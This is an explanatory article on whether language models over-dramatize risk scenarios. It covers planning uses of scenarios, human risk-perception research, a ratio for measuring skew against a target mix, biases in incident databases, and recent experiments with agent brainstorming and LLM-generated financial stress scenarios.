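# Dramatization bias in risk scenarios generated by language models

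## Scenarios for planners and the suspicion that models dramatize them

Dramatization bias is the suspected tendency of language models to write risk scenarios with too many vivid, violent or story-like failures and too few likely, ordinary ones. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A scenario is a short account of how a situation could unfold that helps someone prepare for it. Planners in government and business, and people who test AI systems, now ask language models to list or narrate what could go wrong. If the scenarios are too dramatic, these users may prepare for the wrong things.

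An emergency planner at a water utility in a mid-sized city might ask a model for ten ways the service could fail in the next five years. The two answers below are invented to show the contrast and did not come from a model.

| A dramatic answer (invented) | An ordinary answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| A dismissed engineer still has his passwords. On a holiday weekend he enters the control system, silences the alarms and raises the chemical dose. The night shift notices nothing. By morning the emergency rooms are full and the mayor is on television. | A pump bearing wears out in August. The utility has no spare, because purchasing cut the stock last year, and the supplier needs fourteen weeks. Pressure drops in the hilltop districts, and residents boil their water for six days. |

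Neither answer is wrong, and a utility that never thought about sabotage would be careless. But if nine of the ten answers resemble the one on the left, the utility holds drills for a poisoning and still has no spare pump. The scenario set, meaning all the scenarios a planner works from, should therefore be judged as a whole. The right number of each kind depends on what the planner needs the set for.

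### What planners use scenarios for

Scenario planning is much older than language models. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) traces its prominence to the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Shell's planners prepared scenarios ranging from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo came, the company's leaders had already thought through such a disruption.

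In *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020), the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures lists several uses for scenarios. A company can test its strategy against several futures, look for threats and opportunities, and choose trigger points for contingency plans. It can then monitor which future seems to be developing. These uses don't require a forecast, and the Task Force describes scenarios as "what-if" narratives. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five "plausible and stretching" futures for testing assumptions and policies.

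Planners usually judge scenarios by five criteria, which Abdelwahed and colleagues collect from the literature:

- A scenario is plausible if it can happen. It need not be likely, and planners commonly treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible.
- It is internally consistent if its parts fit together. A blackout that stops every pump cannot also have those pumps pushing contaminated water into homes.
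- It is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand, so relevance depends on who is asking.
- It is challenging if it upsets what the organization expects.
- The set as a whole is differentiated if its members differ in structure and are not variations on one base case.

The criteria in this list don't include likelihood, so they are a poor filter for dramatization. The sabotage story is possible, internally consistent, relevant to the utility and contrary to expectations. The worn bearing may even do worse on challenge, since every engineer at the utility knows that bearings wear out. Differentiation helps only against repetition. A set with a poisoning, a dam burst, a cyberattack and a hostage-taking is well differentiated but leaves out ordinary failures such as a broken pump.

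Scenario sets are usually small, which makes this problem worse. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures suggests three or four scenarios for a company with a mature process, so one unnecessary catastrophe takes up a quarter or a third of the set.

However, a count of bad endings can't by itself show that a set of scenarios is biased, because some sets are grim by design. Bank stress tests use scenarios from the tail of the loss distribution, where outcomes are rare and very severe, to find out whether a bank has enough capital to survive. Government planners also tilt their scenarios deliberately. The Government Office for Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* left out any new government intervention so that policymakers could test their own ideas against each future. All of its scenarios were difficult as a result, and the report warned readers that a more positive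 future was still plausible.

### Vivid risks in human judgment

The suspicion about models draws on research on people. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. It often works because common things are easy to recall, but it fails when an event is memorable for another reason, such as horror or heavy news coverage.

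The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They gave 111 students and 77 members of a civic organization in Oregon pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans, and by what factor. The students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many. Stroke caused 85% more deaths than all accidents together, but only a fifth of the students chose stroke, and their average answer put accidents ahead by a factor of 25. In a later experiment, participants estimated the number of deaths directly and thought diabetes killed about half as many people as fire, when it killed roughly five times as many.

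People made two different errors. They overestimated rare causes of death in general and underestimated common ones. Among causes of similar frequency, they also gave higher estimates for sensational events such as homicide, floods and tornadoes than for quiet ones such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. The same distinction applies to models, since a model could overestimate rare events in general without favoring vivid ones.

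Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the press was partly responsible for these misjudgments. In 184 days of a local newspaper, they found 9.6 times as many reports of homicides as of suicides, although suicide was more common, and no reports of deaths from diabetes. They also tried to correct the bias by telling some participants that people tend to overestimate how often memorable and heavily publicized deaths occur and asking them to avoid doing so, but those participants did no better than the rest.

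Later data do not support part of the lesson that textbooks have repeated ever since. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed the 1978 data together with two later replications, from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage over-represented dramatic deaths in all three datasets. People's own estimates showed a matching distortion only in the 1978 data, and the three datasets together gave moderate evidence that no such distortion exists. Pachur compared rankings, a coarse measure that could miss smaller errors. The number of deaths of each kind that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates in every dataset.

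This correction weakens the argument that language models must dramatize because people do. But it also suggests that people use personal acquaintance to discount the news, which a model that learns mainly from text can't do. Whether the skew in what people write down reaches the models' scenarios has to be measured.

There is some direct evidence that models share human errors of judgment, though on a different task. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The models got each question twice, once plainly and once with a known trigger for bias, such as an irrelevant number that tends to sway people's answers. On questions of judgment, the trigger moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Prompts that warned the models against such biases made the judgment errors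 slightly worse; the remedy tried in 1978 had also failed. The study did not ask for scenarios, so the result makes dramatization a little more believable but does not establish it.

### The pull of a good story

Vivid scenarios can displace ordinary ones through frequency estimates, and perhaps also through fiction. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels. If so, they will overrate futures that make good entertainment, which he called "Good-story bias". He gave the example of a film in which human heroes drive off an invasion of robot warriors. Sudden extinction without warning may be far more probable, but few people would pay to watch it. Bostrom advised raising one's confidence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. He presented the bias as a reason for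 people to suspect their own judgment, not as a finding, and called the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

A related error, the conjunction fallacy, has firmer experimental support. People often rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts when the added event supplies a cause or a motive. The combination can never be more probable, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens.

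In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested professionals at a forecasting congress, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

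The arithmetic is harsh on long stories. The invented sabotage at the water utility needs five things to go wrong:

1. The engineer's passwords still work.
2. They reach the dosing controls.
3. He manages to silence the alarms.
4. The night shift notices nothing.
5. The water reaches homes before anyone shuts the valves.

Suppose he does make the attempt, and each of the five steps has a generous 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step easy to believe will tend to find the story easy to believe too. If they give the story the same 70% chance as each step, they overestimate it by a factor of about four.

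Ordinary failures have the opposite structure. A loss of pressure can come from a bearing, a power cut, a burst main, a late delivery, a software update or a tired operator. If ten such causes are independent and each has a 5% chance of occurring over the planning period, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. No single cause is dramatic enough to make a good story, so a list of stories can easily leave out the most likely failure.

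A detailed scenario can still be useful to planners. It does not need to be probable, and its details often let a team rehearse its response. But it is a mistake to treat a persuasive scenario as a probable one. Because a language model can easily add names, motives and times of day, its readers have many chances to make that mistake.

### Five complaints in one word

People who say that a model dramatizes may mean any of five things. The examples in the right-hand column are again inventions.

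| Complaint | What it would mean | A set from the water utility with mainly this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Too severe | Tail outcomes take a larger share of the set than its purpose calls for (tail skew) | Droughts, floods and treatment failures that each cut off the city for months, with no villain and no plot |
| Too violent | Attackers and deliberate harm appear more often than they should | Vandals, cable thieves and a brawl at the depot, with repairs done by the next day |
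| Too story-like | Characters, turning points and single chains of causes crowd out failures with many small causes | A clerk spots a billing error, her manager ignores her, and the refunds prove her right |
| Too pessimistic | Bad outcomes get higher probabilities than they deserve (a directional tilt) | A sensible list of burst mains and pump faults, each with twice the probability that the maintenance log supports |
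| Too alike | The scenarios repeat one failure under different names | The same worn bearing at ten pumping stations |

A model can have one of these faults without the others. Bostrom's film shows that a severe outcome doesn't always make a good story, since sudden extinction is as severe as an outcome can be but makes a poor plot. A model can also focus on severe outcomes without being pessimistic. It might fill its list with catastrophes but, when asked, give each a very low probability, in which case its choice of topics would be skewed but its probabilities could still be accurate.

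The remedies also differ. A planner whose ten scenarios all involve worn bearings needs more kinds of failure. A planner whose model doubled the probabilities can keep the list and correct the numbers, while one whose scenarios all have a culprit may have to ask the model a different question. Evidence for one complaint is therefore weak evidence for the others. An experiment that counts how often a model escalates a simulated war doesn't show whether the same model would account for the spare pump.

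## Deciding what mix of scenarios a planner needs and measuring the gap

The right scenarios depend on the planner's purpose, so measuring a set's bias starts with choosing a target mix, which is the share of the set that each class of failure should make up. Most planning calls for one of four mixes.

| Target mix | What decides a class's share | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | How often the class occurs | Staffing, spare parts, routine training, tests of everyday reliability |
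| By expected loss | Frequency times severity | Prevention budgets, insurance |
| Equal coverage | Every class gets the same share | Checking that a response plan exists for each kind of failure; early work, before anyone has frequencies |
| Tail only | Only rare, very severe outcomes count | Stress tests of whether an organization would survive |

The repair crew at the water utility needs scenarios weighted by frequency, because it will spend most of its year on pumps and burst mains. The finance director needs them weighted by expected loss, since one flood can cost more than twenty years of worn bearings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising that organizations should allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. But a costly failure that nobody can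 prevent may deserve less money than a smaller one with a cheap fix.

British emergency planning comes close to equal coverage. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a public list of the most serious risks facing the country. It has 95 entries, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Planners describe each risk by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. A pandemic, with a likelihood of 5–25%, and a much less likely national power outage each get their own entry. Likelihood and impact are rated on separate five-point scales, so readers don't have to guess either from the number of entries. Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lets officials drop a scenario with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years.

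Bank supervisors use unlikely, extreme scenarios. In the "severely adverse" scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% and share prices fall by about 58%. The document also includes a baseline scenario close to the average of private forecasts, in which unemployment ends at 4.2%. The Federal Reserve states that neither scenario is its forecast.

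### The over-representation ratio

The gap between a set and its target can be written as a simple ratio for each class:

over-representation ratio = the class's share of the set ÷ its share of the target mix

A ratio of 1 means the class has the share it should have, a ratio of 2 means it has twice that share, and anything below 1 means it has too little.

In an invented example, a company has logged 1,000 outages and measures losses as multiples of the loss from a typical configuration error. A language model has written 50 outage scenarios for the company's planners.

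| Class | Outages in the log | Loss per outage | Total loss | Generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | 600 | 1 | 600 | 5 |
| Operator error | 250 | 3 | 750 | 6 |
| Equipment fault | 120 | 5 | 600 | 9 |
| Storm | 28 | 50 | 1,400 | 12 |
| Attack | 2 | 400 | 800 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 4,150 | 50 |

Attacks make up 36% of the scenarios (18 of 50) but 0.2% of the outages, so their ratio by frequency is 180. They cause 19.3% of the loss (800 of 4,150 units), so their ratio by expected loss is about 1.9. The next table gives the ratio for every class. Its last column treats storms and attacks as the tail and splits the target between them in proportion to each class's total loss.

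| Class | By frequency | By expected loss | Equal coverage | Tail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.5 | target is zero |
| Operator error | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.6 | target is zero |
| Equipment fault | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | target is zero |
| Storm | 8.6 | 0.71 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| Attack | 180 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.99 |

A planner has to choose the target mix first, because it determines whether the set has too many storms or too few. By frequency, the set has nearly nine times as many storms as it should, but by expected loss it has too few. Cutting both storms and attacks because they seemed dramatic would therefore make the set worse for budgeting. For a stress test, the set has about the right share of attacks, and its main fault is that it includes 20 ordinary scenarios.

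The figure of 180 is alarming, but matching the log by frequency would also cause problems. Attacks would make up, on average, a tenth of one scenario in a set of 50, so most sets would leave out a class that causes almost a fifth of the losses.

The figure of 1.9 is fragile because it rests on only two attacks. If the log had contained five, their share of the losses would have been 37%, and the same 18 scenarios would have been slightly too few. Chance could easily account for the difference, since a company that averages five attacks per thousand outages will log two or fewer about one time in eight. The finding by frequency is more robust, because five attacks would still give a ratio of about 72.

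Equal coverage has a different weakness. The answer depends on how the planner divides scenarios into classes. With five classes, attacks should fill 20% of the set. If the planner splits attacks into ransomware, sabotage and theft, there are seven classes, and the three attack classes together should fill 43%. The ratio drops from 1.8 to 0.84 even though the scenarios are the same. Planners should therefore fix the class list before they read the model's scenarios.

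For a tail-only set, someone must decide where the tail begins. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) defines two standard measures. Value at risk at the 95% level is a threshold that losses stay within 95% of the time. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In the outage log, the value at risk is 5 and the expected shortfall is 46. If each attack caused a loss of 4,000 units instead of 400, the value at risk would still be 5, but the expected shortfall would rise to 190. Value at risk can mark where the tail begins, but expected shortfall is the better guide to how severe a stress set should be because it reflects the size of the losses in the tail.

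Real outage logs also show that a cause's share of incidents can differ from its share of losses. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, collects reports of telecom failures and counts the user hours lost. One user hour is one customer without service for an hour. Power cuts caused 15% of incidents in 2018 but half of the lost user hours, according to ENISA's *Annual Report Telecom Security Incidents 2018* (2019).

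The loss figures also vary widely from year to year. ENISA attributed 41% of lost hours to human error in 2020 and 90% in 2021. It recorded about 5.1 billion lost hours in 2021, roughly five times the 2018 total. A planner who based the expected-loss target on a single year would prepare mainly for that year's largest accident. Several years of data give a steadier target, though one huge event can still dominate them.

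### Setting a target without a log

Many planners have no log, especially for new technology, but they can ask experts instead. Saeri and colleagues did this for AI in late 2025 with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then may revise their answers. The 272 experts took part in up to three rounds covering 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

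MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page that charts the results, turns each spread into one number:

expected severity = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, and so on up to p₅ for catastrophic harm. If the experts give the five levels 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the expected severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55. The chart also plots the probability of substantial or worse harm, which is 50% here.

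Expected severity is useful for ranking risks, but it doesn't measure expected loss, because the levels run from 1 to 5 in equal steps while the harms they represent grow by factors of a hundred or more. Severe harm means a financial loss of $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion. In the example, the 5% chance of catastrophe contributes a tenth of the expected severity, but it would contribute more than three quarters of the expected dollar loss, even with the smallest possible catastrophe and the largest possible loss at every other level. Using expected severity as a budget target would give the tail far too little.

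Risks with similar average severity can also differ in the tail, so a planner building a stress set needs the probability of catastrophic harm. With no new safety measures, the panel gave false information and dangerous AI capabilities nearly equal expected severity (3.44 and 3.49), but it put the chance of catastrophic harm at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

These figures are opinions, and they may share the bias toward dramatic scenarios that a planner is trying to detect. Saeri and colleagues note that their panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as likelier than proven forecasters do. People especially worried about AI may also have been more likely to take part. The team also suspects that security disasters were easier to picture on its scale than gradual social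 change. So if a model's scenarios match the panel's priorities, both may be right, or both may overrate the same vivid risks.

### Seeking the tail on purpose

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that planners for advanced AI need more extreme scenarios than any record would support. They start from the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's name for the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. In the outage example, a kind of failure that has never occurred has no entries in the log, so its target share is zero whether the target is based on frequency or expected loss. A single scenario about it would count as infinitely over-represented.

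Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those not yet imagined. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group, where no one can estimate their probability or cost. In their proposal, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and passes it to insurance underwriters, who estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost. The agency publishes the story with the updated estimates and then writes another.

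Security planners make a related argument about the "failure of imagination", a phrase from the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, recount that American agencies had received warnings about aircraft as weapons but did not act on them because they thought the plot very unlikely. People tend to round small probabilities down to zero. One remedy is to set probability aside temporarily and consider only what an event would do. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, took this approach. It exposed a shortage of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities, problems that would matter in many other emergencies too.

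These are good reasons to write extreme scenarios, but not to mix them into a list whose readers expect to see what usually goes wrong. Montgomery and Nelson themselves warn that a few exotic scenarios can crowd out more numerous commonplace ones. They cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for surprise favored weapons on hair-trigger alert and very fast decisions, which made an accidental launch more likely, so the skewed set of scenarios may have added to the danger.

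Labelling a set of scenarios as stress cases avoids much of this trouble. The Federal Reserve publishes its recession scenario next to a baseline. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) describes its worst cases as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". Carpenter and colleagues open with an exercise in which the US terrorism insurance program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an invented radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario gives a date and a street corner, yet no insurer would take it for a forecast. Carpenter and colleagues also propose having different people write the scenarios and set the probabilities, which they expect to restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency.

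The 50 outage scenarios have no such label. A reader who sees 18 attacks among them may reasonably conclude that attacks are common. If each scenario were labeled with its class and an estimated likelihood, the planner could separate the stress cases from the everyday ones, and a tester could reweight the results.

### Skewed reference records

Comparing a scenario set with a reference record, or body of real cases, assumes that the record is accurate, but many such records favor dramatic events too. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the database's contents as "public incidents", meaning cases notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. A research assistant assembled much of the early collection by reading the first three pages of Google results for a series of searches.

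*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. A chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral passes these filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never reach the database.

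Small differences at each filter compound. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a dull one has a 50% chance. The dramatic failure then has a 53% chance of reaching the database, compared with 1.6% for the dull one.

Researchers who work with these databases report several kinds of skew:

- Slow harms go missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing emotional dependence rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.
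- Large, English-speaking AI companies appear too often, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).
- Reports rise when AI is in the news and may fall once it becomes routine, a problem that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes. A growing count may therefore reflect attention instead of harm.
- One entry can stand for one case or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

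A record that over-represents dramatic events makes a dramatic set of scenarios look closer to normal. Suppose journalists had compiled the outage log and covered both attacks, half of the storms and a tenth of everything else. The log would hold 113 outages, and attacks would be 1.8% of them. The ratio for attacks would fall from 180 to about 20 for the same scenarios. Because a news-based record already over-represents attacks, a high ratio for attacks against it is strong evidence of dramatization by frequency, but a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that the set is sound.

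Internal logs are usually better, especially when they include near misses, failures that someone caught before they did harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting such records from the organizations that run the systems, and points to aviation's confidential reporting scheme as a mature example. It also suggests calculating how much unreported cases could change a result. If the outage log is missing 250 outages of unknown cause, the true share of attacks could be anywhere from 0.16% to 20%, and the ratio by frequency anywhere from 1.8 to 225. Most of that range is unrealistic because a company would notice 250 attacks, but only outside knowledge of that kind can narrow it.

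### Measuring a model's scenarios

A fair measurement starts with a written purpose, a target mix and a list of classes, all set before the model writes anything. It then has six parts.

1. Sample repeatedly. A single list may be a fluke, so the planner should put the same request to the model many times, each in a new conversation. Even if all 50 outage scenarios were independent, chance alone would leave a margin of about 13 percentage points on either side of the 36% for attacks. Scenarios in the same list are not independent, because a model that has just described a storm may avoid a second one. Ten lists of five therefore give better evidence than one list of 50.

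2. Blind the coders. The people who classify the scenarios should not know who wrote them, since a coder who expects drama from a model will tend to find it. The planner can shuffle the model's scenarios together with human-written ones and with real cases from the log, all rewritten to the same length and format. Two coders should work separately and compare their answers. A language model can help with large sets. MIT uses one to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, and reports that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But a model might share the lean of the model that wrote the scenarios, so people should check a sample.

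3. Code cause and outcome separately. The British register has one entry for the loss of drinking water, which is an outcome, and another for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, which is a cause. A cyberattack that cuts off the drinking water fits both. With separate codes, a planner can tell whether a set has too many attackers or too many disasters. Coders should also note contributing causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* recorded one main failure for each incident and so could not measure the chain behind it. In the case of the worn pump bearing, that rule would drop the purchasing decision that left the utility without a spare.

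4. Code severity, violence and likelihood on three separate scales, since a set can be skewed on one and sound on the others. The severity levels need concrete anchors suited to the user. The MIT study's "substantial" level begins at $1 million or one death, which would put most of a small utility's bad days in the bottom two levels. Likelihood needs extra care, because frightening stories lead people to neglect probability, as Montgomery and Nelson explain. Coders could rate it from a bare list of events, without the names and the weather. They also need a fixed period. The British register assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, and a steady 5% chance over two years is about 12% over five.

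5. Compare with people. Experts who receive the same request may also write too many attacks. If both sets have a ratio of 100, the planner still has a poor set, but replacing the model with a committee would not improve it. The comparison with the target shows whether the set is fit for its purpose, and the comparison with people shows whether the model made things worse.

6. Vary the prompt. "What could go wrong?", "List our main risks" and "Describe our most common failures" are different questions, and a model that answers the last one with sabotage has a more serious fault than one that does so only when someone asks for risks. If attacks fill a third of the set under one wording and a twentieth under another, a single figure for "the model's bias" would mislead. The planner should report the ratio for each wording, along with the exact model and the date, because a later version may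 behave differently.

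## What models produce when asked to list risks

A direct test of dramatization would compare a model's list of risks with a log of real failures. Several recent experiments use other standards of comparison, such as raters' opinions, an economic forecast or safety engineers' judgments. They still give a fair picture of what models write and how much it depends on the wording of the request.

### Six agents and three rounds of consequences

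*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) uses a brainstorming method called the Futures Wheel. A group writes an idea in the middle of a page and asks what would happen next. The group then asks the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds.

In place of a human group, the team used six agents, meaning six separate instances of one language model with different instructions. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model well behind the best of late 2026. Each agent had its own attitude toward AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The agents considered four products:

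- a chatbot companion for lonely people, which is already in wide use
- a soft toy that answers children's science questions, which had reached the beta stage
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, which companies were trying out on a small scale
- an app that would match people who want to die with assisted-dying providers, which existed only as a concept

The team ran the procedure 30 times for each product. The agents named the first effects, then the effects of those, and finally the "systemic" consequences for society. Each agent sorted its own final consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and another model removed duplicates. The average number of consequences ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. After sorting and deduplication, 27 distinct risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

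Many of these risks are enormous in scale. The agents suggested that a toy that answers science questions could lead to entrenched cultural narrow-mindedness and then to international conflict. They listed widespread social unrest as a risk of the chatbot companion, and extremism, fractured international relations and geopolitical conflict as risks of the assisted-dying app.

But the agents were instructed to describe effects of this size. In the third round, each agent had to name a consequence with a significant impact on international markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The agents also had to state every consequence as a present certainty.

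Suppose an agent had to analyze a worn pump bearing at a water utility in this way. The first round could produce low water pressure in the hilltop districts, and the second could produce postponed operations at a clinic there. In the third round, one clinic is too small a consequence, so the agent has to connect the bearing to a public health crisis or a collapse of trust in public services, however unlikely the connection. Such a prompt can be expected to produce a severe list, so the list is only weak evidence of tail skew in the model.

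The model's default is clearer in a pilot without the six attitudes. Over 90% of the pilot's third-round outputs were risks, although the prompt asked for consequences in general. Adding the attitudes, which are just a few adjectives, cut that share roughly in half, to about 37% for the toy (32 of 86) and 53% for the griefbot (58 of 110).

The products and the definition of "systemic" may explain part of that default. The team chose the products partly because they could plausibly cause systemic risks, and the definition focuses on health, safety and rights, which encourages answers about harm. The agents also gave no probabilities, so the pilot shows only which outcomes the model mentioned.

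The lists also omitted environmental risks and included few technical ones. Social effects made up between 42% and 78% of the agents' risks, depending on the product, while technical risks made up 7% to 9%. Dead batteries, server outages and bad software updates do not appear in the lists, although a request for systemic effects would exclude most of those anyway. Laypeople and experts who did a similar exercise also left out the environment. The electronic waste from mass-produced toys came up only in interviews with senior specialists.

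Repeating the prompt did not fill the gaps, because the number of distinct risks leveled off after about 20 runs and the mix of topics barely changed between runs. In shorter trials, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5 also wrote mainly about social effects and almost never about environmental ones. A planner would gain little from asking such a model the same question more than 30 times.

### Catastrophes in the language of administration

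The team wrote that laypeople "dramatize" and agents "bureaucratize". Laypeople wrote that griefbots could make society collapse and that many people could die. For the same product, the agents wrote about rising compliance costs, fragmented regulation and courts overloaded with lawsuits over avatars.

The paper lists 103 of the agents' risks. None has a character or a scene, and only about ten involve crime, cyberattacks, extremists or conflict between states. Each follows a single chain of causes, as the prompt's template required. The lists may be too severe for many purposes, but they are hardly too violent, and they don't read like stories.

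The comparison group was 84 people recruited online, half experts and half laypeople, who worked through three rounds of consequences on a screen, some with the option to ask an AI for help. Some of the most ordinary failures came from laypeople who worked without AI. They wrote that sales of the toy could fall, that the assisted-dying app could close for lack of users, and that children who learned ahead of the curriculum could be bored in class. The agents' lists include no failures this small.

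The model may tend to produce large outcomes where people do not, or it may have followed the request for systemic effects more faithfully than online participants did. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because no group of agents received a plain request for things that could go wrong.

The team then had 170 experts rate the agents' risks and another 120 rate the human-written ones. The raters did not know who or what had written the risks. On five-point scales, the agents' risks for each product averaged between 3.57 and 3.84 for likelihood and between 3.51 and 3.70 for severity.

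According to the paper's summary, raters found the human-written risks more likely and more severe. The paper's detailed comparisons, which cover three of the four products, do not support that. The agents' averages in these comparisons differ slightly from the overall averages.

| Product | Who wrote the human risks | Likelihood, agents / people | Severity, agents / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | People alone | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.69 / 3.44 |
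| Toy | People with AI help | 3.79 / 3.46 | 3.69 / 3.26 |
| Griefbot | People alone | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.68 / 3.40 |
| Griefbot | People with AI help | 3.71 / 3.75 | 3.68 / 3.45 |
| Assisted-dying app | People alone | 3.79 / 3.81 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Assisted-dying app | People with AI help | 3.79 / 3.69 | 3.78 / 3.47 |

The agents' risks scored higher on severity in all six comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.43 points. They scored clearly higher on likelihood in two comparisons and about the same in the other four. The gaps in severity are small, and some of the difference may come from the raters, because different people rated the two sets.

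Outcomes with high likelihood ratings may still be unlikely. The rating scale included no time period, and products that hardly exist yet have no long record of failures. Most of the risks also combine two events, such as cultural narrow-mindedness and the international conflict that follows from it, which can lead to the conjunction fallacy.

The senior specialists were more skeptical. One doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse, and another thought it far-fetched to blame such companies for suicide rates. Fröhling and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to identify a broad range of risks and experts to judge them.

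### Severe words and mild numbers

Severity ratings are subjective, but in a financial stress scenario severity is a number that anyone can compare with a forecast. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) asked two models for scenarios of economic crises in the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies. The current version of the paper reports runs from August 2026 with GPT-5.6-luna, a compact OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much older model from Meta.

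Each scenario gave economic growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate for late 2027, along with a written rationale. Soleimani measured severity mainly by the growth shortfall:

growth shortfall = growth in the forecast − growth in the scenario

The forecast came from the International Monetary Fund. If the forecast was for 1.5% growth and the economy shrank by 2.5% in the scenario, the shortfall would be 4 percentage points.

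Soleimani wrote 30 prompt templates, each about a different kind of crisis. Each template also suggested a range for the shortfall, in one of three tiers (contained, severe or systemic). Combining the templates with seven countries and four settings for the background information gave 840 scenarios per model.

GPT-5.6-luna's average shortfalls were 2.0 points for contained crises, 4.0 for severe ones and 6.3 for systemic ones. Each was within 0.2 points of the middle of the suggested range, despite an instruction in the prompt not to default to the middle. The ten scenarios that did the most damage to the main test portfolio all came from one template, about financial contagion from emerging markets.

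Soleimani then removed only the suggested ranges from the prompt. The average shortfall dropped from 3.85 to 2.20 points, and the spread between scenarios fell by more than half. Yet the model labeled 95% of the new scenarios "severe" and none "contained". With the ranges in place, a shortfall of about 2 points had been typical of a contained crisis.

The prompt still asked for a severe scenario, which explains the label. But the model chose a shallow downturn when it had to set the magnitude itself, and that is harder to reconcile with the idea that models push every scenario toward catastrophe. The experiment tested one model, and only on economic crises, so it has no bearing on whether a model would choose a cyberattack over a broken pump.

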